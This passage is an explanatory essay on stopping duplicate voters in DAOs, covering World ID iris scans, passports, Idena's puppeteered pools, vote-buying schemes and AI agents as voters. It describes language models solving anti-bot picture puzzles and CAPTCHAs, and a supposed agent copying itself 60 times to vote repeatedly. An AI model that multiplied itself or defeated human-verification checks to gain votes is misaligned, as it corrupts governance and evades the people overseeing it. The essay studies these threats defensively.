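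The *IRIS Performance Card*, which World publishes with its software, reports tests of how often World's program misses duplicates. On a public set of pictures from 132 people, at a setting that allowed one false match in 10,000, the program failed to recognise 0.6% of genuine pairs, compared with 3.4% or more for older open-source programs. In a separate test on Orb pictures of 98 people, it missed fewer than one genuine pair in 10,000 at a setting of one false match in a million. Most of the 98 were paid participants, who had no reason to avoid recognition. A person seeking a second vote might squint, use eye drops or wear patterned lenses. The Orb rejects blurred and badly aimed pictures, which should stop the crudest attempts, but the published rates don't measure how often a determined cheat succeeds.

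NIST's *IREX 10* is a continuing independent test of iris-recognition programs. It runs developers' programs on pictures the developers have never seen, with 500,000 people enrolled. In May 2026, according to NIST, one commercial program missed about one enrolled person in 200 while raising a false alarm in 1% of searches. NIST's pictures come from everyday use, and earlier research found that nearly all of the best programs' failures happen because people blink, move or look away. World's in-house results look better partly because its camera rejects pictures with these problems.

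*Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation* (Khan, Flynn and Czajka, 2026) describes two programs from the University of Notre Dame as the first open-source ones on NIST's table, so World's open-source program had apparently not been through NIST's own test by then. Khan, Flynn and Czajka also ran World's program themselves, under NIST's testing rules and on eight academic collections of iris pictures, one of them taken from dead people. World uses a modified version for pictures from the Orb, so tests of the public version are limited evidence about the live system.

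### Sold IDs, stolen passwords and regulators

In the easiest attack, someone scans their own eyes with the Orb while showing it another person's QR code, and the other person then controls the ID. Buterin wrote in July 2023 that this seemed to be happening already. At the time, neither Worldcoin nor Proof of Humanity was seeing many attacks with faked faces, because it was cheap to hire low-paid workers to sign up. Buterin expected that most people, who had never heard of these systems, would hold up a code and scan their eyes for $30.

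Buterin's remedy is to let sellers enrol again and cancel the ID they sold, which makes a sold ID a poor purchase. But sellers would need to know they can do this and have an Orb nearby. The remedy doesn't work when owners rent out their IDs for a single vote.

The people who run the scanners are another weak point. TechCrunch reported in May 2023 that hackers had installed password-stealing software on the devices of several Orb operators, the contractors who sign people up, and gained access to their operator accounts. Worldcoin said the hackers had not accessed users' personal data.

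Recruitment has caused the most trouble. World regularly gives ID holders its own digital currency, and regulators and reporters have questioned whether poor people who have their eyes scanned for money have really consented. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022, based on interviews in several countries, that recruiters had misled people and collected more data than the company admitted. Buterin, however, argues that the payments give people a reason to learn what the ID is worth and to cancel one that somebody else controls.

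Authorities on four continents have intervened:

- **Africa.** Kenya's government suspended sign-ups in August 2023. In May 2025 the country's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there.
- **Europe.** Spain's and Portugal's data-protection authorities ordered temporary halts in March 2024. In December 2024 the authority in Bavaria, which leads on the case for the EU, ordered World to introduce a deletion procedure that complied with European law. World appealed and argued that its split codes are anonymous.
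- **Asia.** Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered an end to scanning in May 2024, and Indonesia suspended registration in May 2025.
- **Latin America.** Brazil's authority banned payment for iris scans in January 2025.

Some of these orders were temporary and others could be appealed, so World may no longer be barred in some of the places listed.

World's general answer is that the data it holds is no cause for concern. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes a company statement saying that the Orb deletes its pictures after sending an encrypted copy to the user's phone, that the company never has access to the pictures, and that the outside parties holding the code fragments are not allowed to share them.

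The dispute over deletion matters for voting because a right to be forgotten is hard to combine with a guarantee of one vote each. If World deletes a person's iris code, its system will register them as a new person at their next scan. World would have to cancel the old ID when it deletes the code, and a DAO would still need a snapshot to stop the person voting under both IDs. If World keeps the code to prevent this, it keeps a record of the person's body against their wishes. The conflict might be resolved if the code counted as legally anonymous, but the code must still match that person whenever they return to an Orb, since that is its purpose.

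In April 2026 Sada said that 18 million people had scanned their irises and had used their credentials 150 million times, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. That is about eight uses per person, but the total doesn't separate votes from logins. The number of people has grown from about 10 million in mid-2025 but is still only about 0.2% of humanity. Biometric Update attributes World's recent changes of direction to the difficulty of getting people to visit an Orb. World has responded by adding Orbs in New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and by offering a service that brings one to a group of customers.

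World ID's newest customers use it for simpler things than elections. In October 2026 the video-call service Zoom adopted it to mark callers as human, and the financial firms Bain Capital and VanEck adopted it to keep out bots. World also sells tools that protect concert tickets and let an AI agent show that a verified person is behind it. One person having two IDs would be a minor nuisance in all of these uses but fraud in a close vote, so World's commercial success is weak evidence that the system is good enough for DAO governance.

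### Passports on a phone

Government documents can replace the Orb. Most newer passports contain a chip that a phone can read, and several projects now use the chip to produce a zero-knowledge proof that the holder has a valid passport, without revealing whose it is. Buterin reports that a government project in Taiwan uses these proofs and that the EU is taking them seriously for its digital identity work.

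Passport checks work almost exactly like World ID for the voter, but the errors are different. A person with two citizenships can have two passports and so two votes, while a stateless person has none. A hostile government could also issue millions of fake identities. A DAO that accepts every country's passport is therefore only as secure as the least honest passport office, but accepting only trusted countries excludes people because of where they were born.

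Citizens also cannot create their own government ID or control how the state issues it, as *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025), from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out. The group worries that websites will demand proof of ID more often once people carry digital IDs on their phones. Zero-knowledge proofs limit what a website learns, but not how often it can request proof.

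### One identity system or several?

Buterin supported proof of personhood in both posts, but by 2025 he saw the rule of one identity per person as a risk, whether it is enforced with iris scans or passports. Many people now keep one account under their real name and another for things they don't want an employer or a government to see. If every website requires a one-per-person ID and gives each person a single fixed account, people lose the second account and have less privacy than they do today, despite the cryptography.

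An official could also force someone to hand over *s*, then recompute H(*s*, proposal 12) and look up the ballot. The official could do the same for every other vote the person has cast. Buterin mentions a defence in which the application helps compute the value, so the user can't reproduce it alone. But somebody then has to keep the application running, which is awkward for a DAO whose contracts are meant to run unattended.

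Buterin would ideally let a person have several identities, with *N* identities costing *N*² to match their benefit, which also grows as *N*². Suppose one member of a DAO is ten times as rich as another. The richer member can afford ten times as many votes and, with ten times as much at stake, gains ten times as much from each one, so the total benefit is 100 times as large. If costs rise at the same rate, a person could afford a second identity for privacy, but a thousand would be far too expensive.

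Charging such a price has the same problem as the Circle team's rising wallet fee, because somebody has to know how many identities a person already has. Buterin proposes accepting credentials from many unrelated issuers. Most people can get a few, such as a passport, a Google account and a World ID, but each additional kind is harder to get than the last. No official can demand all of a person's credentials, because nobody else knows which ones that person has. Mistakes also do less harm, because someone with damaged eyes can use a passport and a stateless person can ask acquaintances to vouch for them. Buterin warns that these benefits disappear if any one issuer gets close to 100% of the market.

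The main argument for a single universal scan is equality. As Buterin argued in 2023, each person can have only one biometric ID, while a rich and well-connected person can collect many vouches. A scan also admits people who know nobody in the system, which networks like BrightID could not easily do. India's Aadhaar program has shown that scanning can work for about 1.4 billion people. It compared every new enrolment with all the earlier ones, because a second identity would have brought a second set of welfare payments. However, Aadhaar depends on a state and protects privacy much less than World does.

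Buterin's later argument is the stronger one for social media, where a few spare accounts do little harm and can protect people. In a vote, though, people who take the trouble to get more identities would get more votes than their neighbours, which identity checks were meant to prevent.

The two approaches can also support each other. A network of acquaintances needs trusted accounts in every community to grow from, and Buterin proposes using millions of biometric IDs for this. A DAO would still depend on the scanners at first, but a flaw in them would matter less each year.

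A DAO can also require more than one credential. Suppose it accepts World IDs, passports and vouching, and counts each credential only once per vote. If any one is enough, a person with all three can cast three ballots. If the DAO requires two of the three kinds, a person with one of each can vote only once, because a second ballot would need a fourth credential. But people with only one credential can't vote, and a dual citizen with two passports, a World ID and a vouch can still vote twice. Requiring all three kinds would stop the dual citizen from voting twice, but would also exclude anyone who lives far from an Orb.

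## Does verifying every person keep their votes independent?

A DAO that required two or three credentials from every member could be fairly sure how many people it had, but it still wouldn't know who was deciding how they voted. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Idena, a blockchain that verified thousands of people. About two dozen operators ended up controlling at least 40% of its accounts.

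Idena relies on presence, the fact that a person can only be in one place at a time, and holds its gatherings online. The simplest version of this approach is Ford's pseudonym parties, where everyone gathers in person at once and each person leaves with one code. People already travel to concerts, rallies and religious services without being paid, but somebody has to hold an event within reach of every voter and repeat it whenever the codes expire.

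### Six puzzles in two minutes

Idena opened in August 2019. Every one to three weeks, all its members log in at the same hour and get two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Each puzzle shows the same four pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a story. In an example from *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, by Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025), somebody mixes flour with other ingredients and fries the dough to make pancakes. Members make the puzzles from pairs of random words, and the correct answer is the one most members choose.

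The puzzles are meant to keep out bots. Everyone solves them at the same time, which is meant to keep out duplicates because someone with two accounts has to solve twelve puzzles in the two minutes. Based on anecdotes, Idena's team thinks a few people can manage two accounts and very few can manage three. Members who pass two sessions get a vote, and those who miss or fail too many lose their accounts.

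Idena pays each account in its own currency, partly for passing the session and partly for running a node, a program that helps keep the ledger. It locks 20% of these earnings as a stake, which the owner can withdraw only by closing the account for good. This makes accounts hard to sell. Buyers know that a seller can keep a copy of the private key, close the account after the sale and take the stake, leaving them with nothing. A buyer would also have to solve the account's puzzles every few weeks at the same time as their own.

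### How the pools came to light

Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, follow Idena from its launch to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both hold its currency, so they had a motive to present the puzzles as sound, but little reason to exaggerate how badly the project had gone. Ohlhaver has no financial interest in it. Most of the paper's evidence comes from a public ledger that anyone can check. The evidence on key sales is weaker because the paper explains why sales should have been rare but doesn't count them.

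As Idena grew to more than 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months, groups of accounts began sending all their spendable earnings to one wallet at the same moment. The money went on to currency exchanges and never came back. Independent people don't behave like this, so one program probably held all the keys. Modified copies of Idena's software also appeared, which hid the key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team they had found more than 500 people willing to attend the sessions if paid in local currency.

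Ohlhaver and colleagues use the term "puppeteer" for someone who controls the accounts of real, verified people, usually in exchange for a small payment to them. Some of these people never knew that their account had a key, and others knew the key but not what it was for.

An account typically earned between $2 and $14 a round for up to half an hour's work. Nobody knows how much of this the operators passed on, but they could afford to pay local wages. The median wage was about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so half an hour cost about 36 cents in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia. Even in a $2 round, an operator paying those wages would have kept $1.64 per Indonesian account and 91 cents per Russian one. An Indonesian operator who later admitted to running more than 1,400 paid accounts could have made about $2,300 in a $2 round at that wage.

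Idena first tried to warn the puppets by adding messages to the puzzle screen, which made little difference. In March 2021 it changed the rules so that any group of accounts could openly form a pool and share one node. The operator no longer needed the members' keys, and the whole pool counted as one voter. The change brought pools into the open, as intended, but also made them much cheaper to run. *IIP-5*, an Idena rule proposal (midenaio, 2022), puts the rent of a server for one node at $7 to $10 a month. An operator with 100 accounts would have paid $700 to $1,000 a month before the change and $7 to $10 after it.

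Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while accounts in no pool fell from 62% to 27%.

### Who held the keys?

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operator held the members' keys:

- many accounts joining the pool, or closing, at the same time or one right after another;
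- accounts handing the operator money they had earned before they joined;
- the operator keeping the members' earnings, and collecting their stakes when their accounts closed.

Every pool showed the first sign, and nearly all showed the others. One partial exception, an Egyptian pool, sent some money back to its members. Its operator had posted a video of children, and it was unclear whether anyone had paid them or they thought they were playing a game.

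Transfers between the 31 pools showed that some had the same owner, leaving 23 separate entities. In May 2022 these entities made up less than 0.6% of the network's independent participants but controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The 40% is probably an underestimate, because another 84 pools, each with between 16 and 100 accounts and together holding 21.5% of the network, went unexamined.

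An operator who holds someone's key isn't necessarily a puppeteer, since people might hand over a key for convenience, much as they leave money with a bank. Operators with about 14% of the network's accounts openly admitted that they paid people to attend. The argument that the rest were puppeteers is indirect. After March 2021 an honest operator didn't need the keys, nobody advertised a key-keeping service, and no member complained on Idena's forums of being cheated. Operators did complain about participants who had obtained a key and left with the money. The members' silence is weak evidence, as Ohlhaver and colleagues partly concede. But whether the members understood the deal hardly matters for a vote, because the operator could have cast all their ballots either way.

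### Why the puppeteers didn't take over the vote

The operators took much of the money but very few of the votes. Each pool counted as one voter, so the large pools had about 2.4% of the votes even though they had 61% of the accounts. The accounts outside pools were 27% of the network and had about 89% of the votes.

This protection lasted only as long as the operators cared more about money than voting power. An operator could release the accounts from a pool, wait three rounds, and get one vote for each. The 23 entities had about 40% of all accounts, and only 27% of accounts belonged to no pool. If all 23 had released their accounts together, they would have had about 57% of the votes. They would have needed a node for each of some 6,000 accounts, at a cost of $40,000 to $60,000 a month. None of them tried it, but Idena's votes mostly decided the rules of its own software. A DAO with a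 $10 million treasury would give operators a much better reason to pay for the nodes.

### Paying people to lock up money

Idena's members responded by changing who earned the rewards. Under *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022), members could add their own money to their stake and earn a share of the rewards that grew with the stake raised to the power 0.9. Extra stake did not give them extra votes. According to AlexaBlockchain's *Quadratic Staking By IDENA Network Brings Higher Returns For Smaller Investors* (2022), the network voted for the change on August 29, 2022. Accounts outside pools had most of the votes, so they could pass it.

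The square root in quadratic voting rewards anyone who can split a holding across accounts, and raising holdings to the power 0.9 does too, though much less. Under the 0.9 power, a member who puts 100,000 coins into one account gets a weight of about 31,600. A puppeteer who spreads the same coins over the accounts of 1,000 verified people gets about 63,100, or twice as much. midenaio saw this and still thought the 0.9 power worthwhile, because it gave pools a reason to lock up money in each account. A puppet who found the key could then close the account and take the coins.

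Later proposals extended the rule to payments for running nodes, inviting newcomers and making extra puzzles. midenaio modelled the change in node payments using data from one round:

| Group | Reward before (coins) | Reward after (coins) |
|---|---|---|
| 618 members running their own node | 28,282 | 110,085 |
| 38 operators of pools with more than 50 accounts | 240,810 | 163,868 |
| The 3 richest members running their own node (average each) | 49 | 3,655 |
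| The 419 with the smallest stakes (average each) | 46 | 44 |

Members outside pools gained nearly fourfold as a group, but the gain went to those with money to lock up. Two-thirds of the members outside pools would have earned slightly less than before.

By June 2023 the pools with around 1,400 accounts had gone (midenaio, 2023, *IIP-11*), but the whole network had also shrunk, from a peak of 15,778 accounts to 1,639. More than 4,000 accounts had been outside pools in spring 2022, so well over half of the people who had never joined a pool must have left or joined one. The new rewards may have driven some of them away, but the price of Idena's currency had also been falling, and the figures don't separate the two causes. Some of those who stayed found new ways to profit. *IIP-12* (midenaio, 2023) describes people who accepted invitations from rich members, collected the newcomer's reward,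 closed the account and looked for another rich member to invite them.

midenaio also thought that an attacker could still win a vote by paying enough people to attend and running a node for each. The proposed remedy was to ignore the votes of any account whose stake was below 0.5% of the median stake among the 100 richest accounts. At the time this came to 323 coins, and 861 of the 1,639 accounts had less. Most of those 861 already had no vote of their own, because they were new or belonged to a pool, but around 120 did.

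The threshold makes an attack only slightly more expensive. Outvoting the remaining 778 accounts would take 779 new ones with 323 coins each, about 250,000 coins in total. That is roughly four times what a typical member of the richest 100 had staked. Idena set out to give each person one vote regardless of wealth, but four years later it required voters to own a minimum amount of money.

### Is a puppet the same as a colluder?

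Ohlhaver and colleagues think Idena succeeded in filtering out bots, but it failed to filter out humans who act like bots. They argue that, in general, filtering out such humans is the same problem as preventing collusion.

Suppose that 50 friends trust one of them to run their accounts and share out the money fairly. Their transactions look the same as those of a puppeteer with 50 puppets. The two groups differ only in what the members know and whether they could refuse, and the blockchain records neither. Over the years, the friends may also stop paying attention until their manager is effectively a puppeteer. Any automatic rule that takes votes away from puppets will therefore take them away from the friends as well. Gitcoin's matching formula has a similar flaw, since it can't distinguish a ring of fake donors from loyal supporters of a single project.

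This seems right about what a program can learn from transactions, but the general claim is too broad. For example, three members of a DAO might all vote the way somebody else wants. An operator holds Rosa's key, which she has never seen. Tomas has promised his vote to a buyer for $10 but still has his key. Ilse always votes as her trade union recommends. A program that looked only at their ballots might treat them alike. But if all three changed their minds on the morning of the vote, Ilse could vote differently, and so could Tomas, though he might lose his $10. Rosa couldn't, because she doesn't have her key.

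A DAO can partly test for this difference by asking all three to show their faces and cast a ballot with their own key. Tomas and Ilse could do this, but Rosa couldn't. The test remedies puppeteering but not collusion, so they are not quite the same problem. However, it can turn the first into the second, because the operator can give Rosa her key, tell her how to vote and pay her for an extra five minutes. The operator is then buying her vote instead of stealing it, which puts her in the same position as Tomas.

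Ohlhaver and colleagues also extend the idea of collusion to people who think alike because they get their information from the same sources. Elections don't treat this as a fault, and they count votes equally however voters formed their opinions. Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest favoring proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree, but leave the details to later work. This might produce better decisions, but like Gitcoin's formula, it would give less weight to people who honestly agree.

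### Bribes that software enforces

Someone who wants to buy Tomas's vote runs the risk that he will take the money and vote the other way. People who rent token votes don't face this risk, because the holders have already delegated those votes to the seller. With one vote per person, the buyer needs some other assurance. If ballots are public, the buyer can look up how Tomas voted and pay him afterwards, or write a contract that does so automatically.

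Secret ballots keep a vote buyer from checking how a seller voted, and "Dark DAOs" are meant to get around this. They rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip. It runs a program that even the chip's owner can't alter, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Tomas puts his voting key inside. The program signs only the ballot the buyer has chosen, and it pays him when it does. The buyer doesn't have to trust Tomas, and nobody outside the scheme can tell how many others have signed up.

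Cryptographers have proposed three main defenses. One is to make it impossible for voters to prove how they voted. Changeable ballots do this by letting voters send encrypted ballots that cancel their earlier ones, so Tomas can show the buyer a genuine ballot and then quietly replace it. But whoever decrypts and counts the ballots can see how each person voted and could sell that information. This defense also assumes that Tomas is free to send a second ballot, which he isn't if his only key is inside the sealed chip.

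A second defense, the proof of complete knowledge, deals with the chip. Voters show that they can use their key for anything they like, which they couldn't do if a program restricted the key. Voters who can prove this can't sell an enforceable promise, because they remain free to break it.

The third approach makes sharing a key expensive. MACI, a voting system that Buterin proposed in 2019, requires each voter to put down a deposit that anyone with the voter's key can take. Idena's locked stake works similarly.

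Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that puppeteers would get past all of these defenses. A proof of complete knowledge shows that somebody has free use of a key, but not that the right person does. The Russian operator could have produced one for every account. Changeable ballots don't help people who don't know they have a key, and the operator would be casting the ballots anyway. Deposits deter people from giving their keys to strangers only if they know what they are giving away, and most of Idena's puppets didn't.

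They also suggest that stopping one kind of fraud encourages the next cheapest. Idena made it hard to sell an account, so operators paid for people's time instead. On this view, the trade in World IDs is a sign of weak protection, and puppeteering will follow once World stops the sales. This is plausible, but Idena is weak evidence for it because the obstacles to selling accounts seem to have been there from the start, so there is no earlier period of easy sales to compare with.

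The older remedy is a polling booth. Voters mark their ballots alone and carry out no proof of their choice, so an operator who brings 500 people can't check how they voted. Pseudonym parties could include booths, because the voters are already in the building. If organizers only hand out codes, an operator can wait by the exit and buy them. Idena couldn't offer a booth because its members took part from home or from an operator's office. Even with a booth, a buyer can pay opponents to stay away, which anyone can check, or promise every member $10 if the proposal passes.

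### Can AI models solve the puzzles?

If software can solve Idena's puzzles, an operator no longer needs to pay people to solve them. Ohlhaver and colleagues say that bots had not managed to create fake accounts by May 2022.

Plesner and colleagues tested newer models on puzzles from Idena's early rounds. They had one program describe each picture in words, then asked a language model which order made a better story. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, got 77.9% right, and a combination of 15 models got 85.2%. People had got 95.3% right. Idena requires a score of at least 75% for "verified" status, which gives a member a vote, and at least 92% over 24 or more puzzles for its highest status, "human".

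A rough calculation shows what these scores would mean for a bot. It treats each puzzle as independent and ignores Idena's other rules. It also assumes that an account becomes verified by solving 9 of the 12 puzzles in two sessions:

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Chance of at least 9 out of 12 | Chance of at least 23 out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.9% | 74% | 2% |
| 15 models together | 85.2% | 91% | 11% |
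| An average person | 95.3% | over 99% | 69% |

Software could probably already gain votes, though it would rarely have reached the highest status. Plesner and colleagues warn that Idena's use of the puzzles for security might be flawed.

The test could overstate or understate how well AI can now solve Idena's puzzles. The puzzles date from before August 2022, when Idena began adding visual noise to the pictures to confuse AI, so later ones may be harder. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and most saw only short descriptions of the pictures. The pools may also have made the puzzles easier. midenaio (2022) reported in *IIP-7* that large pools produced puzzles centrally from a few templates, such as someone waking up or a painter at work, and that somebody could train an AI on those.

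Models have since become much better at related tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in *HLL* (2026), a test on ten types of interactive CAPTCHA, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It still made mistakes when clicking icons in a given order or rearranging a board. The test didn't include Idena's puzzles, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a picture story that people solve 95% of the time is unlikely to stop current models for long, if at all. Once models can solve these stories, a puppeteer could replace the 500 people on the payroll with software.

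## Which of these barriers hold when the participants are AI agents?

An operator who replaces 500 hired people with software is still one person posing as many. The same software could also take part openly, like the agent in the opening example that made 60 copies of itself, which each returned to vote. Copying an agent duplicates its model, memory and instructions, and each copy can create its own wallet, so a community that wants to limit such voters needs something that copying doesn't duplicate.

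### What copying does to each method

| Method | What 60 copies of one agent can do | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Token voting | Divide one holding among themselves, for no extra votes | Yes, but it measures wealth |
| Quadratic voting | Hold a slice each and gain votes | No, apart from the cost of each wallet |
| Computing puzzles, all at one time | Pass for as many members as their hardware can run | Yes, but it measures hardware |
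| Vouching | Vouch for one another and befriend real members | Only partly |
| Iris scans and passports | Nothing, since an agent has neither | Yes, by excluding every agent |
| Timed puzzles online | Attend any number of sessions at once | No |
| Gatherings in person | Nothing, unless people collect codes for them | Yes, by excluding every agent |

Money holds up best as a barrier, because under token voting an agent gains no votes by dividing its tokens among copies. But token voting doesn't stop the copies from together earning more than one agent could and buying more tokens. It also gives an agent without tokens no vote.

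Douceur's computing puzzles were a poor way to count people, but they can limit how many copies of an agent run at once, because each copy needs hardware. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of credentials for agents, notes that a human attacker depends on the "slow recruitment of human proxies", while an attacker with agents needs only enough computing power. Computing power is still a limit, but anyone can raise it by renting more machines.

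Methods such as SybilRank would catch a cluster of copies with few outside links. But they assume those links are hard to form because an attacker has to deceive real members one at a time. An agent can hold many conversations at once and keep them up for months, which should make each link easier to form, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. The methods could also wrongly flag 60 copies with separate jobs, which might know mostly one another at first and so look like a fake cluster.

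A community could instead try to identify the agents themselves. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes four kinds of evidence: a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behavior, a cryptographic key, and a link to a human owner. All agents running on the same model share a fingerprint, whether they are copies of one agent or belong to strangers. Copies given the same tasks should behave much alike. Anyone can generate more keys, so only the human owner is hard to multiply. The paper proves a theorem on "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but it covers one agent passing itself off as another, not one owner registering a thousand agents.

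### A register that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain, so that an agent can look up an unfamiliar agent before paying it. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. The ratings are reputation scores rather than votes, but they are also vulnerable to Sybil attacks because each wallet counts as a separate reviewer.

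Only roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 agents on the registers had a valid file that listed at least one service. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and 15% on Base. If every agent on Ethereum's register had one vote, the top 1% of wallets would have 58.5% of the votes. That overstates the power of some of these wallets, because certain platforms register agents for other people and then hand them over.

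A new wallet needs coins to pay its first fee, so somebody has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil reviewers. They traced each reviewer's wallet back to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's funder, and so on, and flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source, on one blockchain or across several.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
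| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | about 40% | about 95% | over 90% |
| Typical fee for one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

About 45 wallets wrote nearly all the ratings on BSC. Removing the flagged ratings would leave about 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, three-quarters on BSC and nearly nine in ten on Base with no rating.

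A shared funder doesn't prove a shared owner, as Gitcoin found when it tried a similar test on its donors. This rule would flag a company that pays its customers' first fees, and it would miss a careful operator who funds each wallet from a different source. Still, the behavior of the largest groups supports the suspicion of shared ownership. They worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels each time, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

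The ratings also had little supporting evidence. Between 95% and 100% of the records with a readable file contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made any of the payments that agents use to buy services from one another.

An election would avoid some of these problems, because a ballot has a fixed value and each account can cast only one. But the incentive to cheat would probably be stronger, because a DAO's treasury can hold millions of dollars. Reviewers flooded the register even though the typical agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments.

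Xiong and colleagues recommend making influence harder to gain, by requiring a deposit, a history of payments or a verified identity, and capping the combined weight of reviewers with the same funder. Deposits and payment histories tie voting power to wealth again, and requiring a verified identity again raises the question of whose identity it is.

### Eighty-eight agents per owner

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts. It became famous at the end of January 2026, when it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz then found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

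The site didn't limit registrations, so a short program could have created millions of agents. Eighty-eight agents per owner is an average, and a few owners with such programs may account for much of the total. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, treat the ratio as some evidence of fabricated identities. But the ratio would be the same if owners openly ran many bots each.

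Moltbook also couldn't check that an "agent" was an AI, as Wiz's Gal Nagli pointed out (quoted in Fortune, 2026), so a person with a script could post as one. An electorate reserved for agents would need a test that keeps humans out, but most methods in this field are meant to keep machines out. The exposed database also contained every agent's login key, so an outsider could have voted as any of them, even if Moltbook had kept a perfect list of distinct agents.

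### AI delegates in DAOs

AI agents already vote in DAOs, though with other people's tokens. The best-documented case is Event Horizon, a voting pool in the Arbitrum DAO. In September 2024 the DAO lent the pool the votes of 7 million treasury tokens for a year. The loan was meant to encourage small holders to take part by letting each person who used the pool direct far more votes than they owned.

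Event Horizon reported that only 10 to 15 users took part in each proposal for the first six months. In spring 2025 it let users set up an AI agent by answering a few questions, which took less than two minutes. The agent reads the proposals and the forum debate, then votes. Users can preview its vote and step in. Within two weeks the number of voters rose from 10 to 150.

By Event Horizon's figures, each user then directed about 43,000 tokens, worth more than $20,000, which is a strong reason to open a second account. Somebody had apparently done so, as the team described a "recent sybil incident" and blamed it on setting the required Gitcoin Passport score too low. It responded by monitoring IP addresses, blocking services that disguise them, and giving itself the ability to shut down suspicious clusters of agents. The team wrote that it could not tell "with absolute certainty" whether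 each agent belonged to a different human.

The team also argued that agents make the pool safer as it grows, because honest users' agents keep voting indefinitely and an attacker has to outnumber all of them. But an attacker's agents also keep voting indefinitely, as do those of people who lost interest long ago. The argument works only if honest users arrive first and in larger numbers.

The stronger safeguards limited the pool's power instead of identifying its members. Event Horizon proposed to abstain whenever its tokens were likely to decide a close vote. The group that held the tokens for the DAO could also veto the pool's votes. With both in place, a successful Sybil attack would gain little, but honest users would have no say in the close votes their pool could have decided.

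Some delegates objected that the DAO had never agreed to any of this. One wrote in the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates* that the team had predicted more than 2,600 voters, and that announcing a switch to agents was "simply unacceptable". In May 2025 L2BEAT, another delegate, asked the DAO to choose whether to keep the pool at 7 million tokens, cut it to 100,000, or end the experiment. L2BEAT liked the idea of AI voting but wanted the experiment to run where it couldn't swing a decision.

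The pool was still active around December 2025, when it backed a plan to reward Arbitrum's delegates. According to chvax.eth, in *[ARBITRUM] Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program*, the rewards would depend only on a delegate's voting record and publishing reasons for each vote. Software can easily meet both conditions, so such rewards could encourage more AI delegates.

Event Horizon's agents had no votes of their own, and control over them was divided. Users supplied the preferences, the company wrote the software and could switch agents off, and the DAO's representatives held the tokens.

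Event Horizon asked whether a DAO would prefer 10 humans voting by hand or 10,000 agents that match their owners' preferences 90% of the time. The answer depends on how the agents' mistakes are distributed. If 10,000 owners favor a proposal by 54% to 46%, and each agent has an independent 10% chance of voting against its owner's preference, the proposal gets about 53.2% and still passes. If instead 1,000 agents make mistakes and all of them belong to supporters, it gets 44% and fails. Agents built on the same model are more likely to make the same mistake, so the second case can't be dismissed, and adding more of these agents wouldn't correct it.

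Other examples are thinner:

- On the UOMI Network, agents vote for token holders under rules fixed in advance on the blockchain, according to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026).
- The *House of Stake Updates* thread, from the body that governs the NEAR blockchain, mentions plans for an assistant that might vote autonomously.
- In February 2026 Buterin proposed personal agents, trained on each user's past actions, that would vote in DAOs. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with the diagnosis of low turnout but promotes its own system, in which people vote for themselves in secret.

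*DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI voter on more than 3,000 past proposals without casting any real votes, and its choice matched the actual result about 93% of the time. If most of the proposals passed, a program that always voted yes would also have scored well. Xia and colleagues found no DAO that caps the voting power of AI agents.

### One credential per human

The main remedy now proposed is to trace every agent to a verified person. Reid and colleagues recommend combining a limit of at most one root credential per human principal with a visible link from each agent to its principal. A reputation system can then detect when agents that endorse one another all belong to the same person.

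World released a version of this for agents, called AgentKit, in early 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes it as a way for people to delegate their World ID to software. Guides from Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents, and AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, explain the steps:

1. A person has their irises scanned by an Orb and gets a World ID.
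2. The person registers the agent's wallet in AgentBook, a contract on World's blockchain.
3. The agent contacts a website and signs a message with that wallet.
4. The website checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook, and finds an anonymous number that stands for one verified human.
5. The website applies its own rules to that number.

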